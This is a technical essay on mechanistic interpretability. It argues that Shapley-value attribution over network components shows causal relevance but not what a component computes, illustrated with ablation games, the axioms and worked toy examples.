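# Why a high Shapley value does not show that a component implements a circuit's mechanism

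## Shapley values for network components, and what a circuit claim says

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Neuroscientists, and later machine-learning researchers, applied the rule to networks. They treated the network's parts as the players and its performance as the payoff. Each part's credit depends on how much performance changes when it joins different groups of other parts.

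Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow, so they want to know what a component computes as well as how much it matters. They often infer what a component computes from its high Shapley value. Whether the value supports that inference depends on how the value is calculated and on what exactly is being inferred.

### Components and ablation

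A component is any part of a network that a researcher can switch off separately. In an image-recognition network, it may be a filter, a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. Language models, nearly all of which are transformers, have more kinds of component. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token position as a residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

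Attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers alternate. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from one token position to another. An MLP layer uses its neurons to process each position separately. At the end, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every possible next token. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can remove one head's term from the sum and run the rest of the model.

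Some models replace the MLP layer with a mixture of experts. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 32 such layers, each containing eight feedforward blocks called experts. For every token, a small router network in each layer selects two of the eight, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by the router's scores. Each of the model's 256 experts is a natural component. Despite the name, Jiang and colleagues found no obvious pattern of experts specialising by subject, and philosophy papers and biology abstracts were spread over the experts in much the same way.

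Ablation switches a component off by replacing its output with a baseline value that does not depend on the current input. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary choice, since later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as a built-in constant. Mean ablation removes only the part of the output that varies across the reference inputs.

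### The formula, and a game small enough to work by hand

Let N be the set of all n components. A coalition S is a set of components left intact while the researcher ablates all the others, and the value function v(S) is the output metric, such as accuracy, that the network then achieves. The marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S that does not contain it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the metric when i comes back. The Shapley value φ(i) is a weighted average of these changes over every coalition that lacks i:

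φ(i) = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factorials have a simple reading. Suppose that everything starts out ablated and the researcher restores the components one at a time in random order. As Weisstein, in *Shapley Value*, explains, the weight on S is the probability that exactly the members of S come back before i does. The same quantity is therefore a plain average over all n! orders R, where S(R, i) stands for the set of components that precede i in R:

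φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders R of [ v(S(R, i) ∪ {i}) − v(S(R, i)) ]

Suppose a network has three components, A, B and C, and produces a behaviour only when C and at least one of A and B are intact. Then v(S) = 1 for the coalitions {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}, and v(S) = 0 for the other five. In each of the six orders in which the components can be restored, exactly one component raises v from 0 to 1 and receives the full credit of 1 for that order.

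| Order of restoration | Component that raises v from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C receives the point in four of the six orders, and A and B receive it in one each, so φ(C) = 2/3 and φ(A) = φ(B) = 1/6. The subset form gives the same result. C contributes 1 to {A} and 1 to {B}, each with weight 1/6, and 1 to {A, B}, with weight 1/3, for a total of 2/3. A contributes 1 only to {C}, with weight 1/6.

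Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, analyses an economic version of this game, a market in which some traders own a left glove each, others own a right glove each, and only a matched pair is worth a dollar. With one left glove and two right gloves, the trader with the left glove gets 0.667 and each of the others gets 0.167, because the left glove is scarce. With one right glove and two left gloves, the trader with the right glove would get 0.667, so the value alone does not show which hand a glove fits.

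### From lesioned brains to language models

Neuroscientists had long located functions in the brain by damaging one area and observing what the animal could no longer do. Such single lesions can miss components that back each other up. In the three-component game, ablating A alone changes nothing because B is still there, and ablating B alone changes nothing either. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003), Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues studied small neural networks that steered simulated, evolved agents. They found that contribution scores fitted to many lesions of several units at once predicted the effects of such lesions significantly better than single-lesion scores did. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues then introduced the Shapley value to this work in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004), calling their method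 multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis.

In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) let v(S) be the performance of an organism in which the elements in S are intact and the rest are damaged. They applied the method to laser ablations of sensory neurons in a nematode worm and to gene knockouts in yeast. The yeast study covered five genes that help cells survive ultraviolet damage, and ranked a gene called *RAD18* among the two most important. In the simplified model they fitted to the data, survival always requires *RAD18*, along with contributions from three other genes that are partly interchangeable, which is close to "C and (A or B)". Cells need *RAD18* to modify a ring-shaped protein that holds the DNA-copying enzyme to the strand, but biologists knew this from earlier biochemical work, not from the Shapley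 calculation.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the idea to a large image classifier, Inception-v3, and scored all 17,216 of its filters below the final layer. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, later scored the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral on arithmetic, language identification and recall of capital cities. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, class such work as component attribution, which is related to the better-known methods that assign credit to input features or to training examples.

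### Estimating the value in a large network

Three components form eight coalitions, but Mixtral's 256 experts form about 10^77, too many to compute the exact value. In its ordering form, the Shapley value is an average over all orders, so it can be estimated from a random sample of them. A researcher draws a random order, starts from the intact network, ablates the components one after another and records how far the metric falls at each step. Each pass gives one marginal contribution for every component, and a component's mean contribution over many passes is an unbiased estimate of its φ. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders for Mixtral, which took just under nine days on a single graphics processor.

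Ghorbani and Zou added two shortcuts. With early truncation, a pass stops once performance falls below a set threshold, and the components not yet ablated in that pass receive a contribution of zero. This cut the computation by close to a factor of ten. Adaptive sampling cut it by roughly the same factor again. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval around each filter's estimate and continues sampling only the filters whose interval still includes the cut-off for the top 100. It is designed to find the leading filters, not to measure each value precisely, although on a smaller network its estimates agreed closely with those from plain sampling (R² = 0.975).

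Sampling error is a practical problem, but more computing reduces it. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* reports that results from 1,000 sampled orders correlated perfectly with results from 10,000. Even if every φ were exact, a high value would not show that a component implements the circuit's mechanism.

### The metric and the baseline are part of the question

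A Shapley value is always relative to a particular v. Ghorbani and Zou treat the metric as a black box. It can be overall accuracy or the gap in accuracy between demographic groups, and a filter can rank high on one and low on the other. Dixit and colleagues scored arithmetic by how many digits of the model's answer had to change to make it correct, so an expert's "contribution to addition" is its contribution to that score on 30 pairs of seven-digit integers.

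Recent work extends v further, to quantities that don't measure the model's answers. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) ranks experts in several current open models to prune the least useful ones. It defines v of a group of experts as the number of tokens for which the router selected exactly that group. The scoring step doesn't switch off any experts or check any answers, and Zhang presents the result as an approximation in the style of the Shapley value, not as the exact value. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores each attention head by taking the entropy of its attention, which measures how unpredictable the positions it attends to are, and adding half of each pairwise interaction with another head. A head could therefore score high through erratic attention that doesn't affect any answer. Both scores may be useful for pruning, but neither is evidence about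 a behaviour until a separate experiment connects routing or entropy to that behaviour.

The baseline matters as much as the metric. A component might output the same vector on every input. Zero ablation removes that vector, which may collapse performance if later layers depend on it. Mean ablation replaces the vector with its average, which is identical, so nothing changes. In the same network with the same metric, the component can therefore have a large φ under zero ablation but has a φ of exactly zero under mean ablation. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses another baseline. Its players are the three input channels of a single attention head: the query and key, which together determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it moves. An "absent" channel carries the signal it would have carried on a contrasting prompt. The Shapley values therefore show which channel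 carries the difference between the two prompts, not which channel the head needs in order to work.

### What a circuit claim asserts

A network's computation can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and their connections as edges. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Researchers who publish a circuit usually also make a mechanism claim, a statement of what each component computes, from what inputs, and how the results combine to produce the behaviour.

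Their own example is among the best studied. Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence that first names two people, say Mary and John, and then names one of them again as the giver of something. If the sentence breaks off at "John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of test sentences. Wang and colleagues attribute the bulk of this performance to 26 heads, which on their account carry out a three-step algorithm:

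- Identify the names that have already appeared in the sentence. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend back to the first, and write down the position of the repeated name.
- Remove the duplicated name. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject of the sentence) pass this signal to the final position, where it steers the next group of heads away from "John".
- Output the name that remains. Name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

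The claim specifies what operation each group of heads performs, what information passes between groups, and in which direction. Any of these can be false even if the heads are important, so Wang and colleagues tested the operations themselves. To check that name movers copy names, they took the representation of a name, passed it through a head's output weights, and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The original name was among the top five in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To check that the signal about the duplicate concerns its position, they fed in outputs from sentences with altered positions. The model's preference for the right name fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that fall.

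Even this account has gaps. The circuit keeps 87% of the model's average margin between the two names when everything outside it is ablated. But when the team searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove from both the circuit and the full model, they found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original margin of 3.56. They also left the MLP layers largely unexplained. The task remains in use partly because later results can be compared with this circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives this as a reason for choosing the task.

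### From score to step

Suppose now that a researcher has no such tests, only a table of Shapley values for GPT-2 small's heads on this task, and one head near the end of the network stands out. It is tempting to report that this head copies the name. Written out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. φ(i) is high.
2. So component i matters to the behaviour.
3. So component i performs step X of the algorithm.

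φ is computed only from v, which lists the network's performance for each coalition. For the network with components A, B and C, the list has eight entries. If those entries stay the same, φ(C) is 2/3 whether C copies a name, marks a position, or supplies a constant that A and B both need. Step 3 requires information that the list does not contain. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this kind, writing that their method can identify an expert's contribution to a task but not the parameters or architectural elements that enable the expert to perform it.

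## What the Shapley axioms guarantee about a high score

Researchers who score components with the Shapley value usually justify the choice by its axioms. Ghorbani and Zou adopted it for neurons because it is the only way to divide up a network's performance that has several properties they wanted. Game theorists call these properties dummy (or null player), symmetry, efficiency and additivity. Each is an exact condition on how the scores depend on the value function v, so each lets us infer some things about v from a score.

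### Dummy

If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S that lacks i, then φ(i) = 0. A neuron whose weights are all zero, for example, has a score of zero. A component with a nonzero score must therefore change the metric in at least one coalition. Since φ(i) is the average change in v from restoring i, taken over all orders of restoration, a score of 0.4 means that restoring i raises v by at least 0.4 in at least one coalition. If the metric is an accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, restoring i can raise it by at most 1, so i must raise it in at least 40% of the orders.

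A high score therefore establishes that i is causally relevant, meaning that intervening on i changes the behaviour under some conditions, but it does not show which conditions. In the network that needs C and at least one of A and B, A's score of 1/6 comes only from cases where B is ablated, and B is never ablated in the intact network.

The converse of the axiom is false, because a component can score zero and still matter. Take two components with v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 0. Component 1 raises v by 1 if it comes back first and lowers v by 1 if it comes back second, and the same is true of component 2. Both therefore average 0, although each changes the metric in every coalition it joins. Ghorbani and Zou note that the formula accounts for interactions such as two neurons that help only when both are present or both absent. However, both neurons score 0 if the network performs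 equally well with both and with neither.

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) describes the same cancellation among input features. Its example is an imaginary admissions rule that computes g + d − 2dg and admits applicants whose result is above zero. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. A woman who applies to a department where d is 1 gets 0 and is rejected, while a man with the same application would get 2 and be admitted. KernelSHAP, a common method for scoring input features, gives both her gender and her department a score of 0. Kumar and colleagues also found a near-cancellation in a decision tree they trained to predict office occupancy from the light level and the hour. A light level of 320 raised the predicted probability by 0.16 when the hour was unknown but lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known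 to be 10, so the light level scored only −0.04 in that case.

What a zero score shows also depends on the choice of v. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) compare several choices of v for scoring input features. If v(S) is the model's expected output when an intervention sets the features in S, a feature that never affects that output scores zero, but so can a feature that does affect it, if its positive and negative contributions cancel. They know of no general condition that rules out cancellation, and no evidence that it is frequent.

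If v(S) instead measures how well the features in S predict the outcome, a feature that the full model could do without can still have a positive score. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a causal chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y with noise at each step. X1 adds nothing to the prediction of Y once X3 is available, but it helps when neither X2 nor X3 is. If v(S) is the expected output given the observed values of the features in S, a feature that the model ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

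Ablation most closely resembles setting everything outside the coalition S to a fixed baseline value. A Shapley value of zero may then mean only that the component's output always equals its baseline, as a constant component's output does under mean ablation.

Raskutti and colleagues also discuss MinShap, which replaces the average of the marginal contributions with their minimum. It assumes that a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. Under this assumption, a feature's MinShap score is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing once all the others are present. Ablated networks can easily violate the assumption. For example, C adds nothing when every other component is ablated, so its minimum is zero, but the behaviour disappears without it.

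### Symmetry

Two components i and j receive the same score if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither. A component's type or its place in the network can therefore affect its score only through v. If i and j have different scores, replacing one with the other changes the value of at least one coalition.

Suppose attention head 1 computes which name completes a sentence, a later head 2 copies that name into the prediction, and the network fails if either head is ablated. Then v is 1 for {1, 2} and 0 for every smaller coalition. Swapping the heads' labels does not change v, so each head scores 1/2. The scores do not show which head computes the name and which copies it.

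Models that multiply their inputs produce the same result on a larger scale. Kumar and colleagues show that if the inputs are independent and average zero, v(S) is zero for every set of features except the full one. Each of the d features then receives 1/d of the output, whatever its size. For the input (10, 1, 0.1), all three features score 1/3.

### Efficiency

The efficiency axiom guarantees that the scores of all components add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every component ablated. Game theorists usually set v(∅) to 0, as the examples here do. Efficiency makes the Shapley value an allocation of the game's total proceeds, as *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) puts it. If one component receives a third of the credit for the performance, the scores of the others therefore add up to the remaining two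 thirds.

The scores add up in this way whether or not the behaviour divides into parts. If a network needs all three of its components, each scores 1/3, but no single component or pair produces any of the behaviour. A component's score can even exceed the intact network's performance. Let v({1}) = 0.9, v({2}) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 0.6, so that component 2 does nothing alone and lowers performance when added to component 1. Then φ(1) = 0.75 and φ(2) = −0.15, and component 1's score is 125% of the intact network's performance.

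Shares also depend on how the researcher divides the network into components. If A and B count as one component, as when someone scores whole layers instead of heads, C's score falls from 2/3 to 1/2, because the network now has two components and needs both. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that counting an exact duplicate of an input feature as a separate player changes the other features' scores, even though the model's predictions stay the same.

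### Additivity

If v and w are metrics for the same components, each component's score under v + w is the sum of its scores under v and w. Ghorbani and Zou imagine several hospitals that use the same model but cannot share patient data. Each hospital can score the neurons on its own patients and share only the scores, which add up to the scores for the combined task. For the same reason, a component's score on a test set is the average of its scores on the individual examples.

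Components can have the same average Shapley values in networks that work differently. In one network, every prompt needs both of two components. In another, component 1 alone handles half of the prompts and component 2 alone handles the rest. Both components score 1/2 over the whole test set in both networks. Their scores on single prompts differ, because in the first network both components score 1/2 on every prompt, while in the second the component that handles the prompt scores 1 and the other scores 0.

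Additivity is the most criticized of the axioms. Kumar and colleagues do not consider the sum of two games especially meaningful, and quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The objection is weaker for components, because the sum of two performance metrics is a natural metric.

### One rule for dividing a payoff

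Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. For any group of components T, let the unanimity game u_T have v(S) = 1 if S contains all of T, and 0 otherwise. Components outside T never change v, so by the dummy axiom they score 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they score the same, and by efficiency each scores 1/|T|. Every v is a weighted sum of unanimity games with a unique set of weights, so additivity fixes the scores for every v.

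The weights are known as Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend of a coalition T is what its members achieve together beyond the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it:

d(T) = Σ over all K ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T| − |K|) × v(K)

*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) describes the Shapley value in these terms, as the rule that shares each coalition's dividend equally among its members:

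φ(i) = Σ over all T containing i of d(T) / |T|

In the game of A, B and C, the pairs {A, C} and {B, C} each have a dividend of 1. The full set has a dividend of −1, because A and B are substitutes and the second one to return adds nothing. All other dividends are zero. C therefore scores 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and A scores 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The dividends show that C works with either A or B and that A and B duplicate each other, but the scores combine this information into one number per component.

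Dropping even one axiom allows other rules. Equal division, which gives every player v(N)/n, violates only the dummy axiom. It would credit a neuron whose weights are all zero as much as any other. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) replaces the dummy axiom with a weaker one and obtains a family of rules that mix equal division with the Shapley value. Restoring the full axiom leaves no share for equal division. Dropping additivity instead allows a rule that Kumar and colleagues consider, which gives dummies nothing and divides the total equally among the other players. A, B and C would then score 1/3 each.

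The theorem shows that only one way of turning a table of coalition values into n payments satisfies four conditions on those payments. It leaves open how the network produces the values in the table.

### Four networks with the same scores

The table below describes four networks with three components each. In every network, the components are interchangeable and the intact network achieves v = 1, so the symmetry and efficiency axioms alone fix each component's score at 1/3.

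| Rule | A mechanism that would fit | v with one, two, three intact | Dividend of each single component, each pair, the trio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed | A chain of three steps | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Any two suffice | A majority vote | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, −2 |
| Any one suffices | Three backup copies | 1, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 1 |
| Each adds a third | A sum of separate contributions | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3, 0, 0 |

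Changing the metric can move the same network from one row to another. Suppose that each of three components adds 1 to the logit of the right answer. If the metric is that logit, each component contributes a third of the total increase. If the metric is accuracy, the result depends on how far ahead the best wrong answer starts. Any one component is enough to overcome a lead of 0.5, while a lead of 1.5 takes two and a lead of 2.5 takes all three, even though the components do the same thing in every case.

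The marginal contributions averaged to get φ would distinguish the four rules. When each component adds a third, it does so in every order of restoration. When all three are needed, a component contributes 1 if it is restored last and 0 otherwise. When any two suffice, it contributes only if it is restored second, and when any one suffices, only if it is restored first. A researcher who estimates φ by sampling full orders already has these numbers, so plotting a component's average contribution against the number of components already restored would take almost no extra computation.

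### How much the average discards

The four networks are a small sample of a very large class. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) describes the games on n players as a vector space of dimension 2^n − 1, with one dimension for each nonempty coalition. The Shapley value is a linear map from this space to lists of n numbers, and every such list is the Shapley value of some game. Its null space, the set of games it maps to all zeros, therefore has dimension 2^n − 1 − n. Two games have the same Shapley value if and only if their difference lies in this null space, a fact that *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* (Kleinberg and Weiss, 1985) builds on.

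With two components, the null space has dimension 1, and every game in it is a multiple of the one with v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 0. With three components, the dimension is 4. The language models GPT-2 small and BERT base each have 144 attention heads, so with heads as the components, the dimension is about 2 × 10^43.

This argument counts all possible tables of v, though trained networks may produce only some of them. Accuracy must also stay between 0 and 1. But if the accuracy of every partly ablated network lies strictly between those limits, a researcher can add a small enough multiple of any game in the null space without leaving the range or changing any score. Whether training tends to produce tables in which components hardly interact is an empirical question that can't be answered from the axioms.

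In game theory, the inverse problem is to find every game with a given Shapley value. Faigle and Grabisch (2015), in *Bases and Linear Transforms of Cooperation Systems*, solve it for any linear rule. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014), in *Veto players, the kernel of the Shapley value and its characterization*, give an explicit recipe for the Shapley value. One starts with the additive game, in which v(S) is the sum of the desired scores of S's members. One may then add any multiple of the game w_T, for any coalition T of two or more players. The game w_T has the value −1/|T| for every coalition that contains all but one of T's members, and 0 for every other coalition. For example, adding three times w_T for the full trio to the game "any two suffice" lowers v by 1 for each pair and turns the game into "all three needed".

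Béal and colleagues prove that the Shapley value is the only rule that gives each player its own worth in an additive game and does not change when a multiple of any w_T is added to the game. Insensitivity to these interactions is therefore part of what defines the Shapley value.

*Shapley Residuals* proposes a measure of the loss. Kumar and colleagues place the coalitions at the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Each edge represents adding one player to a coalition and is labeled with that player's marginal contribution. For player i, they keep the contributions along i's edges, set all other edges to zero, and find the game whose differences along the edges come closest to this pattern. The residual is what remains after subtracting that game's differences from the pattern. It is zero exactly when i adds the same amount to every coalition.

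If the features are independent and average zero, every feature has a Shapley value of 1 at the input (1, 1, 1) in both x1 + x2 + x3 and x1 + 2·x2·x3. All Shapley residuals are zero in the first model, but x2 and x3 have nonzero residuals in the second. The residual for x2 and x3 together is zero, so they interact only with each other.

Exact residuals require the value of every coalition, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 players. That is enough for a dozen layers but far too few for 144 heads. The spread of a component's sampled marginal contributions takes less computation and, like the residual, is zero only if the component adds a constant amount (apart from noise in the metric). It would distinguish "each adds a third" from the other three rules in the table, but not those three from one another. Even the full set of dividends contains only the information in v, so it cannot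 distinguish networks that agree on every coalition.

### Fair credit and function

A defender of the Shapley value can reply that nobody offered the axioms as an account of what a component does. Shapley described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", and Ghorbani and Zou present it as a fair way to share a group's reward. On this view, two equally indispensable heads should get equal credit, and a score that favoured the one with the more interesting role would be flawed.

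The reply is right about what the axioms were for, and it answers the objection that the Shapley value gives wrong results. Someone who wants to divide credit for a network's accuracy has good reason to use the value. But the reply includes the concession that the step from "component i matters" to "component i performs step X" needs support from elsewhere. The appeal to fairness also carries over to networks only in part, because a neuron has no claim to a reward. Dummy and efficiency still make sense as bookkeeping rules, and additivity is convenient when there are many test examples. Symmetry ensures that a component's score depends only on its effect on v, which makes the score better suited to dividing credit than to finding out what the component does.

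Kumar and colleagues (2020) conclude that the Shapley framework is ill-suited as a general way to measure feature importance. Besides raising mathematical objections, they argue that it fits poorly with what people want from an explanation. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and a Shapley value averages the answers to many such questions. Kumar and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. Lipton holds that the temperature is the better explanation because long wings require it, whereas either mutation can replace the other.

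This game has the same structure as the one with C, A and B, so the temperature scores 2/3 and each mutation scores 1/6. The ranking agrees with Lipton's preference, but the reason for that preference can't be inferred from the scores. They would be the same if either the right temperature alone or the two mutations together were enough, even though the temperature would then no longer be necessary.

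A high score is also a poor guide to the effect of amplifying a component. Kumar and colleagues consider the one-input model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the input has a Shapley value of 2, the highest possible, but any change to x lowers the output. In a network, φ likewise compares a component's normal output with its baseline, so it does not show that amplifying the component would improve the behaviour further.

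Practitioners often read more into the scores than this. Kumar and colleagues cite research by Kaur and others on data scientists who used SHAP, a software package for Shapley-based feature scores. Many did not accurately understand the scores but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. It is easier to defend Ghorbani and Zou's suggestion that high-scoring filters are natural ones to visualise and interpret. Components on a shortlist for closer study need only make a difference in some coalitions, which a high score guarantees.

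## Necessity and sufficiency

A high Shapley value guarantees that restoring a component helps in some coalitions. It is tempting to conclude that the network needs the component, or that the component can produce the behaviour by itself. To see whether either conclusion follows, let v(S) = 1 if the behaviour appears with only S intact and v(S) = 0 if it does not, with v(N) = 1 and v(∅) = 0. (For a graded metric such as accuracy, a researcher has to choose a threshold.) Four definitions can then be stated exactly:

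- Component i is necessary in the intact network if v(N∖{i}) = 0, so that ablating i alone removes the behaviour.
- Component i is necessary in every working coalition if v(S) = 0 for every S that lacks i.
- A set S is sufficient if v(S) = 1, so that its members produce the behaviour when everything else is ablated.
- A sufficient set is minimal if it contains no smaller sufficient set.

If every working coalition contains component i, then i is also necessary in the intact network, because N∖{i} is one of the coalitions that lack i. The converse can fail, because a smaller coalition may work without i even when N∖{i} does not. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, distinguish the two properties for neurons. They use "necessary circuit" only for the neurons that all minimal sufficient circuits share, and ask separately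 which neurons the network needs in its current configuration.

### Two games

Suppose a behaviour survives if A is intact or if B, C and D all are. When a researcher restores the components in random order, A brings the behaviour back unless it comes last, which happens in a quarter of the orders. A's Shapley value is therefore 3/4, and B, C and D have values of 1/12 each. Yet ablating A in the intact network changes nothing, because B, C and D still produce the behaviour. Ablating any of the other three also changes nothing, because A is sufficient alone, so no single component is necessary.

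In another network, the behaviour needs C and any one of ten interchangeable components. When the components are restored in random order, C brings the behaviour back unless it comes first, so φ(C) = 10/11, and each of the ten scores 1/110. Every coalition that produces the behaviour includes C, but C alone does not produce it.

If restoring components never hurts, a component that is either unnecessary or not sufficient alone can score at most 1 − 1/n. An unnecessary component contributes nothing when it is restored last, and a component that is not sufficient alone contributes nothing when it is restored first. Each position accounts for 1/n of the orders. A and C both reach this limit. Among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a head could in principle score 143/144, or about 0.993, even though the model works just as well without it.

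A low score doesn't rule out necessity either. If a behaviour needs all 144 heads, each is necessary and each scores 1/144.

The full list of scores also does not show whether the leading component is necessary or sufficient, because different rules can give the same scores, as in the beetle example. If the first game's rule changes so that the behaviour needs A and at least one of B, C and D, A becomes necessary and is no longer sufficient, but no score changes. Any game v has the same Shapley values as the game v*(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S), which measures the performance lost when a researcher ablates exactly S in the intact network. Component i adds as much to a coalition S under v* as it adds under v to the coalition of all the other components outside S, so reversing every order of restoration turns one calculation into the other. If v is the first game, v* is the game with the changed rule.

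### When restoring a component never hurts

A value function v is monotonic if restoring a component never lowers v. If v is monotonic and takes only the values 0 and 1, several inferences from a component's Shapley value are valid.

A component i has a positive score φ(i) exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. If φ(i) is positive, some coalition S fails without i and works with it. Any minimal sufficient set inside S ∪ {i} must then contain i, since otherwise S would work on its own. Conversely, if i belongs to a minimal sufficient set, the set's other members fail without i and work with it. This gives i a positive contribution, and monotonicity rules out negative ones that could cancel it. If φ(i) is zero, ablating i therefore has no effect in any coalition.

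The two kinds of necessity also coincide. If some working coalition lacked i, restoring every other component could not break it, so the network would still work with only i removed. No component has a higher Shapley value than a necessary one, because a coalition without the necessary component always fails. A component below the highest value is therefore not necessary. A component with the highest value may be necessary, sufficient alone, both or neither. For example, if any two of three components suffice but one alone does not, all three share the highest value and none is necessary or sufficient alone.

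*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which monotonicity fails. Its toy network reads two bits, x1 and x2, and combines the outputs of six components by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Component 1 outputs x2, components 2 and 3 each output x1, components 4 and 5 each output the XOR of x1 and x2, and component 6 always outputs 0. The duplicate outputs cancel, so the network outputs x2.

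Component 1 is sufficient alone. But ablating any one of components 1 to 5 in the intact network gives the wrong output for some inputs, so all five are necessary there. None of them belongs to every working coalition, because components 2 and 4 together also output x2, and so do components 3 and 5. If v(S) is 1 when S gives the right output on every input and 0 otherwise, the Shapley value is 1/3 for component 1, 1/6 for each of components 2 to 5, and 0 for component 6. Component 2 has half the Shapley value of component 1, although a researcher who ablated one component at a time would find them equally necessary.

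In the same example, the common check of removing one component at a time fails to find superfluous parts. Removing any single member of the set {1, 2, 3} breaks the circuit, but removing 2 and 3 together leaves a working one. Hadad and colleagues call such a set locally minimal. They show that if the test for a good circuit is monotonic, deleting components one by one leaves a set that contains no smaller valid circuit. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, found related problems with the criteria that Wang and colleagues used for the name-completion circuit. Some circuits fail the completeness test but pass it after components are removed, and some that count as minimal contain smaller circuits that pass all the same tests.

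### High scores outside every minimal sufficient set

When contributions can be negative, even a positive score does not guarantee membership in a minimal sufficient set. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) demonstrates this for input features. The paper defines a feature as relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take, and as irrelevant otherwise.

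One of their functions has four binary features. Its output is 1 if x4 is 1 and exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0, because x1, x2 and x3 are all 1. Fixing these three features at 1 guarantees this output whatever x4 is. They are the only minimal set of features that does so, which makes them relevant and x4 irrelevant.

To compute the scores, Huang and Marques-Silva define v(S) as the average output over all inputs that agree with (1, 1, 1, 1) on the features in S. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) works through every coalition of an equivalent function. The table gives the average change when one more feature is fixed at its actual value.

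| Other features already fixed | Change from fixing x4 | Change from fixing x1 (or x2, or x3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3/16 | +1/16 |
| One | +1/4 | +1/24 |
| Two | +1/4 | −1/12 |
| Three | 0 | −1/2 |
| Shapley value (mean of the four rows) | 0.172 | −0.120 |

The irrelevant feature, x4, has the highest score, even if signs are ignored. Learning that x4 is 1 doubles the chance that the output is 1 as long as at least one of the first three features is unknown. Once all three are known, x4 makes no difference.

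Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for any number of features from four upwards, there are functions in which an irrelevant feature scores highest. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input, but an irrelevant feature scored highest in only 1.9%. Trained networks are not a random sample of all possible functions, so these rates may not apply to them.

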